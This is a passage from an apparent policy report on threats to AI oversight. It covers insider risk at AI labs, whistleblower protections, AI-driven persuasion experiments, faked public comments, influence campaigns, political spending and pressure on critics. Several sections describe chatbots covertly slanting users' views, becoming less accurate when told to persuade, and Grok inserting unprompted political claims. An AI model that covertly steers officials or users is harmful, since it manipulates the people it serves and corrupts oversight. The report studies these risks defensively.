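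Staff also need a safe way to admit a mistake. RAND describes a recruiter who persuades someone to copy one apparently harmless file, then threatens to expose them unless they continue. The threat is much weaker if the employee can tell the security team without expecting to lose their job. Anthropic warns in its securities filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they are hired.

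RAND also points out that recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want, and can tailor the lie to the employee's beliefs. A recruiter might approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and claim to have a scheme to slow it down. Many safety researchers hold that view, so the trick is well suited to targeting them. Training should warn them about it, but a programme that treated the view itself as a warning sign would investigate much of the safety team.

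Dismissal and resignation are the two most common sources of strain before an insider incident, according to Istari's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, a summary of the Carnegie Mellon research. Insiders most often take data by email, on removable drives or on paper. RAND's 2026 report recommends that employers promptly end a leaver's access, recover their devices, confirm that they have returned or deleted company data, and remind them of their confidentiality agreements. Even after these steps, a safety researcher who joins a rival still knows which tests the old employer's model failed.

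### How the companies compare with RAND's levels

Each of RAND's levels includes everything required at the levels below it. The 2026 report keeps the same five kinds of attacker and adds measures for protecting research ideas.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Staff measures for weights (2024) | Staff measures added for ideas (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training | Confidentiality agreements that cover research ideas |
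| 2 | Moderate efforts by professionals | Regular training, test phishing emails | Exit procedures, protected reporting of security concerns |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Background checks, six-monthly screening, caps on access | Monitoring of unusual behaviour, spot checks |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Government-standard programme; for people with direct access to weights, one like that for nuclear weapons staff | Surveillance that includes communications, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
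| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Physical protection and counterintelligence support | Only cleared staff of one country, no remote work, possibly living on site |

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that the two companies have yet to fully reach Level 3 (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders. That admission is better evidence than the company's general statement about strict vetting, because a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

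The main obstacle is that security slows research down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Rosen also expects the necessary changes to slow model development. The specialists whom RAND consulted in 2025 disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the burden on research. Of the 20 workshop participants, only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the levels mostly reflect the judgement of security specialists.

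Work has begun on Security Level 5, the highest level on RAND's 2024 scale. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would include personnel security, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls for reaching Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. But RAND designed the scale to measure protection against theft of model weights. Someone who wants to learn of a safety decision early, or to change it, may never need access to the weights, so a company could score well and still leave its safety staff easy to manipulate.

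### When a whistleblower looks like a spy

A safety researcher preparing to report a danger may open documents outside their usual work, copy some of them and contact strangers. A spy might do the same, and monitoring software has no information about motive.

Suppose that 20 of the innocent employees at the company of 5,000 are preparing such reports, and that the software flags half of them. That would produce 10 alerts, compared with 4.5 from malicious staff, so an investigator working through the list would find about two whistleblowers for every malicious employee. Even if the company punished none of the whistleblowers, it would know who they were, and others who heard about it might decide to keep quiet.

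There are serious reasons to monitor safety staff anyway. They can use unreleased models and read unpublished test results, and legal action cannot undo the theft of a model. If the company exempted them, foreign intelligence services would know whom to recruit, and a thief could join the safety team or claim to be a whistleblower when caught. Monitoring may also protect honest researchers by revealing that somebody else is using their account.

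Employees can object that the company is investigating its own critics. It decides what counts as confidential, holds the logs and chooses which breaches to punish. In *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (2026), Abdullahi describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. That allegation could refer to a reckless leak or a justified warning. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom, and confidentiality is likely to keep them from finding out.

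The employees' argument supports limits on how companies use monitoring more than it supports an exemption. California's SB 53 sets some of those limits. As in Illinois, a developer may not punish safety staff for reporting what they reasonably believe is a catastrophic danger. SB 53 also protects them if they report that the developer has broken California's frontier AI law. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

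Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, as they must in Illinois, and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This burden of proof matters in insider-risk cases because a company can nearly always find some breach of confidentiality rules in its records of a person it has watched closely.

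The protection is narrow. It covers only staff whose job includes dealing with such risks, so an engineer who stumbles on a danger may fall outside it. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Other laws fill some of the gaps:

- **California's general whistleblower law** protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government.
- **American trade-secret law** gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected offence.
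- **The EU's whistleblower rules** have applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They also protect contractors and board members, and in some circumstances people who go public.

None of these laws forbids monitoring in itself. RAND's protected reporting at Level 2 covers security concerns but not dangerous models. At Level 4, investigators may examine what staff write as well as whom they write to, so a safety researcher could hardly contact a regulator from work without the company knowing. An anonymous channel is of little use if the company's logs show who opened the form, so it should run on systems that the insider-risk team can't search. A company could also follow the Task Force's advice and give someone responsible for protecting whistleblowers a place in the programme, with the right to review any case against safety staff before the company acts.

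### Suspicion by nationality

Two days after the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, Sexton (2026) published an opinion piece titled *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* Prosecutors had charged one man, Alfozan, and had not accused him of spying.

Nationality is a poor way to find malicious staff, even assuming it is relevant. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are malicious, and that the 500 from one country are five times as likely to be malicious as their colleagues. On average, about 1.8 of the five would come from that country. A company that watched only those 500 people would miss most of the malicious employees and put about 498 innocent people under suspicion. American law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. Stricter checks on everyone who can copy the weights would cover both groups and match the checks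 to the harm a person could do.

Some foreign staff face greater pressure because a government can threaten relatives who still live under its control. RAND cites reports that China has coerced exiles around the world. Employees in that position need confidential help, because they are less likely to tell the security team about a threat if they think the team already suspects them. The strictest level in RAND's 2026 report would exclude foreign nationals from the most sensitive research ideas. This would keep out a few possible spies, but also many of the people best able to assess the risks.

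### Directors, contractors, evaluators and regulators

Senior people are the hardest insiders for a company to investigate, since few security chiefs would willingly investigate directors who can dismiss them. 虎嗅网 reports an estimate that about 90% of companies ignore the risk of a compromised executive, though the figure is probably a guess. It also reports that security teams have no veto. RAND's Level 4 includes vetting investors and others in positions of influence. It also includes telling staff how to report suspicions to an outside body, such as the FBI, when a senior official is involved.

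Contractors often have as much access as employees without the same vetting. The Task Force counts contract staff as employees for this reason, and Gardner and colleagues include trusted outsiders in their risk assessments. Suppliers' systems can also be vulnerable. 虎嗅网 reports that testers examining a third-party system used by Anthropic gained access to meeting notes and pay details within 12 hours.

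Outside evaluators pose a harder problem, because a company that vets and monitors them gains power over the people judging it. It could reject a critical evaluator as a security risk or read a draft finding before the evaluator had settled on it. It would be fairer for evaluators to run their own insider-risk programmes to an agreed standard while the company monitored only its own systems. Small evaluators can't afford a large investigation team, but they can limit access and close accounts promptly when people leave. RAND's Level 4 would bar all third parties from accessing the weights. Evaluators could still question a model through its ordinary interface, but any who needed to retrain it or examine its internal workings would need another way to do so.

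Companies' insider-risk programmes do not cover regulators, and should not, because a developer that monitored its regulator would threaten oversight. The American minimum standards apply to federal agencies with classified information, but not to the state offices in California, New York and Illinois that receive reports on AI risks. Those offices depend on their states' own rules. A developer may restrict physical access to its risk assessments and then, as the law requires, send a summary to an agency whose staff it has no right to vet.

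## Influence campaigns aimed at officials and legislators

An attacker who can't get into an overseer's files can still try to change what the overseer believes. An influence campaign may target one official with tailored arguments, create a false impression of public opinion, or win over the staff, journalists and experts whom the official trusts. The best evidence on persuasion comes from experiments on the general public. Most documented campaigns involve regulators in other fields or legislators, who write the rules that overseers enforce.

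### How much a chatbot can change someone's mind

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with AI models instructed to persuade them. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations moved opinions an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, relative to a control group.

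OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and explanation of it, and trained others on details such as age and political party. On average, this information added only 0.43 points, less than a twentieth of the total effect.

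Other research on personalisation is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person, but also large studies that found little benefit. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

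A spy who had stolen an official's emails would know far more than her age and party, and might know which objections she has raised in private and which colleague she defers to. Hackenburg's team did not test information of that kind, so their result is weak evidence about how much it would help.

The most effective instruction told the model to present facts and evidence. It persuaded people more than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values, but it also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% without it. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points, using about 22 factual claims per conversation. Six or seven of those claims would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

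Inaccurate claims may not make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But if the finding holds, an attacker could persuade an official with mostly true statements, and the manipulation would be hiding who chose them.

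Researchers disagree about why chatbots persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 4,790 conversations and found that calls to action were associated with larger changes of opinion, while explicit sources and numbers were not. This is a correlation, and a chatbot may argue differently with people who are already changing their minds. There is less doubt that chatbots persuade well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive in writing than skilled human persuaders. The experts were the persuaders, so the comparison doesn't show how easily AI persuades experts.

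### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

In all of these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation about a chosen topic. An attacker who controlled an official's AI assistant would have to wait for the topic to come up, or raise it and risk discovery. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under these conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

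Researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other participants used a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

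| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

(A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes vary.) The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero.

One reason is that the topic seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its effect on the other 60% was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so how seldom the topic came up explains only part of the difference. The chatbot also had to keep its arguments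 brief, usually to a passing remark.

A chatbot that promotes a view is more likely to be exposed if it raises the subject often. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users quickly noticed.

The experiment is less reassuring about overseers than about voters. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but someone who drafts AI rules may ask an assistant about them every day. In a separate test, Velez's team paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that covertly favoured it. Their attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is probably closer to the position of a regulator whose assistant has a hidden slant on regulation, though nobody has published a case of that happening.

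### Would it work on an expert?

Paid volunteers are probably easier to persuade than overseers. They have a reason to stay in the conversation, while an official can leave. Velez et al. chose basic income as their topic partly because few Americans have firm views on it. An AI policy expert, by contrast, has already heard most of the arguments for and against licensing AI models and can recognise some false claims. A regulator also has to justify decisions to colleagues and lawyers who weren't in the conversation.

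Those colleagues protect a decision only if they check the argument independently. If they ask the same AI assistant, they may get the same slanted answer and mistake it for confirmation.

Experts also have to decide narrow questions they have no settled view on, such as how much computing power should trigger a reporting requirement. A specialist in administrative law may know little more about that than an interested voter. Firm opinions may not protect people much either. In the basic income experiment, the open conversation moved people with stronger views somewhat less, but that finding depended on how the researchers analyzed the data.

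A single persuasive conversation with an expert will most likely produce a small change of opinion that fades. An official who moves from 20 to 29 on a 100-point scale of support for a proposal still opposes it, but one who moves from 47 to 56 might change their vote. An attacker would therefore do best to find undecided people, and stolen emails and recorded meetings can help identify them.

### Faked letters and comments

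Elected officials use letters from constituents to judge what voters want, and regulators often have to invite public comments before they make a rule. Someone who fakes enough letters or comments can make a minority view look popular.

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would answer letters written by AI. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that they sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 legislators about six issues, including guns, taxes and policing. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, wrote the other half after training on 12 of the students' letters.

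According to the researchers' account for Brookings, the response rates differed by only about two percentage points overall and did not differ on three of the issues. They concluded that legislators are potentially susceptible to misuse of the technology.

A reply shows that an office treated a letter as real, or at least didn't reject it, but not that the legislator read it or changed their mind. Staff often answer with a standard text, and an office that did this for every letter would treat AI-written and human-written letters alike, however badly the AI wrote. Still, the experiment is good evidence that offices did little to filter out AI-written letters, and GPT-3 was a far weaker writer than current models.

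The largest known fraud of this kind did not require such AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments, and in May 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

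About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry funded. The campaign paid marketing companies to collect supporters, and several of these companies invented people's consent and submitted comments in their names. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. More than 9 million other fake comments opposed repeal. One 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million of these, using software and made-up identities.

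The fake comments probably had little effect on the decision. The FCC's chairman had announced his plan before the comment period opened, and the commission approved it 3–2 along party lines in December 2017. The two sets of fakes were also about the same size. But they made it very hard to tell from the comments what the public thought, and millions of real people had their names attached to opinions they had never expressed.

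AI makes fake public comments harder to recognise. In 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao identified more than a million suspicious net neutrality comments because they all followed one template, with synonyms swapped in. An AI model can write each comment from scratch, with a different story and different spelling mistakes.

In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region was deciding whether to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 comments opposing the plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a *Los Angeles Times* story carried by Government Technology. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign. Canary Media reports that the consultant had ties to industry and that the regulator's spokesperson called the number of comments unusually high. The board rejected the rules seven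 to five.

If two members had changed their minds, the result would have been reversed. Nobody has shown that the comments changed any member's mind, and some of the seven may have opposed the rules all along.

It is also unclear how many of the comments were fraudulent. A resident who agrees with a message and asks software to phrase it has done nothing wrong, so a comment is fraudulent only if the person named on it did not agree to send it. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes a request for an official investigation into whether the people named had agreed. ("Astroturf" means fake grassroots support.) The Sierra Club supported the rules, so it has an interest in discrediting the opposition. Only an investigation with access to CiviClick's records is likely to settle the matter.

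Regulators who consult the public on AI rules could face the same problem. Small offices are especially exposed because their staff have to read the comments, so even fake comments that persuaded nobody could delay a rule for weeks.

### Shaping what an official's circle reads

Officials learn much of what they know from other people. A campaign's operators could first identify whom an official listens to, such as an aide, a columnist and two professors. They could then follow what those people write, find arguments they already partly accept, and place supporting material where they will see it. If one of them repeats such an argument, the official hears it from a trusted person who sincerely believes it.

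The most detailed public evidence of preparation for such work comes from the internal documents of GoLaxy, a Chinese company. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked the documents, which reached researchers at Vanderbilt University. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, publishes them as an archive. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the collection is 399 pages long and that GoLaxy grew out of an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

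The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. All those named in the documents were Republicans. The company also said it followed more than 2,000 American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers, along with journalists, scholars and entrepreneurs. The documents don't show how detailed the profiles were or how GoLaxy meant to use them.

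A "profile" could be anything from a psychological portrait to a list of public speeches. Embassies and lobbying firms have long kept files on legislators, and collecting public information about them isn't manipulation. The collection matters more because GoLaxy also described a system, called GoPro, for writing and spreading tailored propaganda.

| | What the documents describe | Evidence of use |
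|---|---|---|
| GoPro | Follows public debate and writes tailored replies automatically | Unclear whether GoLaxy ever used it to write and post propaganda by itself |
| Hong Kong, 2020 | GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages playing down opposition to a new security law | The company's own account; effect unknown |
| Taiwan, 2023–24 | GoLaxy recommended messages that would exploit divisions before an election | Unclear who used them; experts disagree about the effect |
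| Congress | Profiles of 117 members | American officials saw no sign of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States |

Goldstein and Benson claim more than this evidence shows when they write in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy is "already undertaking such operations". Vanderbilt University (2025) wrote more cautiously that the company had "apparently" run AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Some of the documents promote the company's products, and a firm that wants government contracts has good reason to exaggerate. Most of the dated documents are from 2020 to 2023, before today's AI models existed.

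GoLaxy denied building a bot network and called the newspaper's information "misinformation". It also said it had no affiliation with any government body. That is hard to believe, since its website named the Academy as its founder and former American officials confirmed that it had worked with Chinese intelligence agencies.

GoLaxy's file on Congress is therefore evidence of interest in comparable officials and of a stated capability, but not of an attack on them. The published accounts don't connect the profiles with AI regulation.

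### Covert campaigns about AI

So far, covert campaigns about AI policy have targeted the public and people who work on the policy more than the officials who decide it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned.

One group posed as ordinary Americans, complained that AI data centres were raising electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories about power prices. OpenAI believes that its members worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and seemed to belong to a network that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI found no sign that they had spread beyond the social network X.

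Neither group seems to have targeted AI safety rules or written to officials. The data centre posts on X were few and ignored, so they are also a poor explanation for Americans' hostility to data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

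OpenAI needs data centres and was itself a target, so it gains if people associate opponents of data centres with China. Its evidence about the accounts may be sound, but others can misuse it. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected OpenAI's report to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate. An official who concluded from the report that complaints about electricity bills were Chinese propaganda would be misled about their own voters.

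In a domestic case in spring 2026, a "Michael Chen" at a news site called Acutus asked Nathan Calvin for an interview. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found no sign that Chen existed. An AI detector classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as fully written by AI and another 28% as partly so. The site's public code was stronger evidence, because it included a form with suggested questions for an "AI interviewer".

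About 15% of the articles were about AI, and these tended to attack Anthropic and states that regulate AI. Acutus said that, for one article, it had asked each client of an AI safety campaigner's video business whether they would keep working with him. Such questions could damage someone's livelihood even if nobody read the article.

Johnston, who works for a group critical of OpenAI, concluded that Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, appeared to be funding the site. The link was indirect, since a public relations firm called Novus seemed to run Acutus, and Novus's client list included Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. According to Obsolete, a publication also critical of OpenAI, Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor.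 The reply confirms a connection between the site and the group's contractor, but it doesn't establish that Leading the Future ordered the articles or knew about them.

### Open spending on AI rules

Most attempts to influence AI policy are open and lawful. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the chip maker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to the NPR report *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026). (NPR discloses that Anthropic supports it financially.) Open and honest lobbying isn't manipulation, but officials will hear more from companies that can afford more lobbyists.

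AI money also went into the 2026 elections through super PACs, American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Stan cites a count of $79 million across 68 congressional races, most of it from two opposing networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no federal freeze on state laws without them |
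| Main known funders | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic |
| Arm that may keep its donors secret | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Each side accuses the other of acting in its own interest. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a critic of the industry, says Leading the Future exists to block state protections that voters want. According to Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's project on political money, critics of Public First suggest that Anthropic is pushing rules that would benefit its own business. Both accusations may be partly right, but a company can profit from a rule that also benefits the public, so officials still have to judge the rule on its merits.

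The biggest contest was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. The spending against Bores may have contributed to his defeat, but Lasher had co-sponsored the same law.

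The industry did no better in the general election. A week beforehand, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, so their victories are little evidence of its influence. Its largest expenditure on a competitive seat was $4.8 million in the South Carolina Senate race, which it lost.

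Spending can influence legislators without deciding elections. White told NPR that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI regulation. A legislator who drops a bill because of what happened to Bores may never tell anyone why, so this effect is very hard to measure, and election results can't rule it out.

Safety-minded philanthropists also pay for influence. The largest is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded the experiment by Velez and colleagues. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that its grants were funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics objected that the fellows drew attention to distant catastrophes and favoured rules that would suit the leading AI companies. The organisation that placed them denied pushing a policy agenda,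 and the grants were public. But an adviser inside an office has far more chances than an advertisement to shape an official's thinking, so the official should know who pays the adviser's salary.

Disclosure rules leave several ways to hide the source of political messages. Super PACs must name their donors, but the non-profits attached to both networks need not. Anthropic has disclosed giving $20 million to Public First Action, but that group's other donors and all of Build American AI's donors are not public. Advertisements from such groups are lawful, but they come close to failing the concealment test for manipulation because viewers can't find out who paid for them.

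A super PAC can also obscure where its money goes. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* describes a complaint to the federal election regulator against two super PACs in the Leading the Future network. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleges that each paid more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations that listed mail centres as their addresses. If so, the public can't see which firms made the advertisements or sent the messages. This matters in cases like Acutus, where Leading the Future blamed a vendor.

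Reporting schedules also delay the disclosure of donors. Super PACs must report large spending on elections within a day or two but report donations only monthly or quarterly. In a mid-2026 count by Citation Needed, Public First's three super PACs had spent $20.8 million but reported raising only $9.2 million. The delay probably explains part of this gap, and it means that a voter may see an advertisement weeks before its funders appear in any public record.

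Even when officials know the donors, they may misjudge whom a group speaks for. OpenAI says that Brockman donates as an individual and that no outside political group represents the company's views. But Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

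## Pressure on individuals: legal demands, threats, money and job offers

Unlike phishing, pressure works even on people who know exactly what is happening, because resisting would harm them or yielding would benefit them. Security training is therefore little help to an overseer facing a legal demand, a threat or the prospect of a well-paid job. Pressure is also harder to prove than deception, since an official who softens a finding can nearly always give another reason for it and may sincerely believe that reason.

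Much of this pressure is lawful, and some of it is nobody's plan, so only part of it fails the coercion test for manipulation.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In American lawsuits, each side can subpoena outsiders who may hold evidence, which means legally demanding documents or testimony from them. In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, to stop its conversion from a non-profit into a for-profit business. As part of that case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

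Two of them had four full-time staff between them. One was Encode, which had worked on California's SB 53 and so belongs among the advisers who help shape AI law. The other was The Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, described demands that went well beyond links to Musk:

| Recipient | What OpenAI also asked for |
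|---|---|
| Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin | Documents and messages about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI" |
| The Midas Project and Johnston | Every funding source, with dates and amounts; documents about OpenAI's governance and structure |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Documents about SB 1047, a safety bill vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have blocked the conversion |
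| San Francisco Foundation | Everything it had on OpenAI's structure and governance |

In August, while California was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

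Some of those people had spoken in confidence. Someone could use a subpoena this broad to lawfully obtain the kind of contact list that Star Blizzard copied from stolen mailboxes. A court can restrict who sees the documents, but a former employee deciding whether to talk to a watchdog can't be sure it will.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding. The company wanted to know whether Encode was working with its competitors. According to The Decoder, he also said that delivery by a sheriff was standard and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, but had only commented on how it could fit with other standards. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the main aim was to learn who funded the groups and whether those funders held stakes in rival companies. The question was reasonable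 for at least one recipient, because Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015.

This explains the questions about funding much better than the question about SB 53. Someone who wants to know whether Musk pays Encode doesn't need Encode's messages about a safety bill. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was hard to see how even the funding question was relevant to the lawsuit. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so the breadth of the demands doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI set out to frighten its critics. But Kwon defended the subpoenas after they became public, which makes it harder to blame them on overzealous lawyers. No published account describes OpenAI telling a recipient to drop a campaign or face worse consequences, so this isn't a clear case of coercion.

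Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October Calvin had heard nothing more. Johnston also avoided producing everything. In August the judge objected to the scope of OpenAI's requests. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported an order blocking further inquiries into Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and any part Meta had played in it. The Future of Life Institute still received a subpoena on 2 October. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). Unless a higher court revives the case, OpenAI has little reason left to pursue the documents.

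Responding to a subpoena can be expensive even if it produces no documents. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, so a $25,000 legal bill would have taken more than a third of its income. Johnston then looked for legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one said it was because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

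If OpenAI hoped to weaken support for SB 53, it failed, because the governor signed the bill in September. The subpoenas also embarrassed the company. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking up. But Calvin had waited until the bill was law to tell the full story, so that a fight with OpenAI wouldn't distract from the bill's merits. There is no way to know how many small groups saw what happened to Encode and chose to work on a different subject.

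### Promises of silence from departing staff

An AI company has more power over its own safety researchers than over outside critics, and some of that power lasts after the researchers leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

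The secrecy of these agreements was probably worse for oversight than their ban on criticism. A regulator who heard no complaints from former safety staff could not tell whether they were satisfied or had signed an agreement not to criticize the company.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the clause, and that he hadn't known about it. The first point is a weak defence, since a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. OpenAI then told former employees it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise. Two months later an Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also barred criticism. He said Anthropic was removing those terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

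Both companies changed course only after someone complained publicly, and Kokotajlo could complain because he was willing to lose the money. Former staff must still keep trade secrets, and late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people it protects for reporting dangers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

### Threats, violence and exposure

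On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Police found a manifesto that called for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). In June police were trying to identify a possible accomplice, a woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). At a hearing in July, new details emerged about the suspect's mental health and the judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

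Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's building. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it and said that the executive was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. The police made no arrest, and what he said could have been a threat or a sincere but deluded warning. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin its employees' children.

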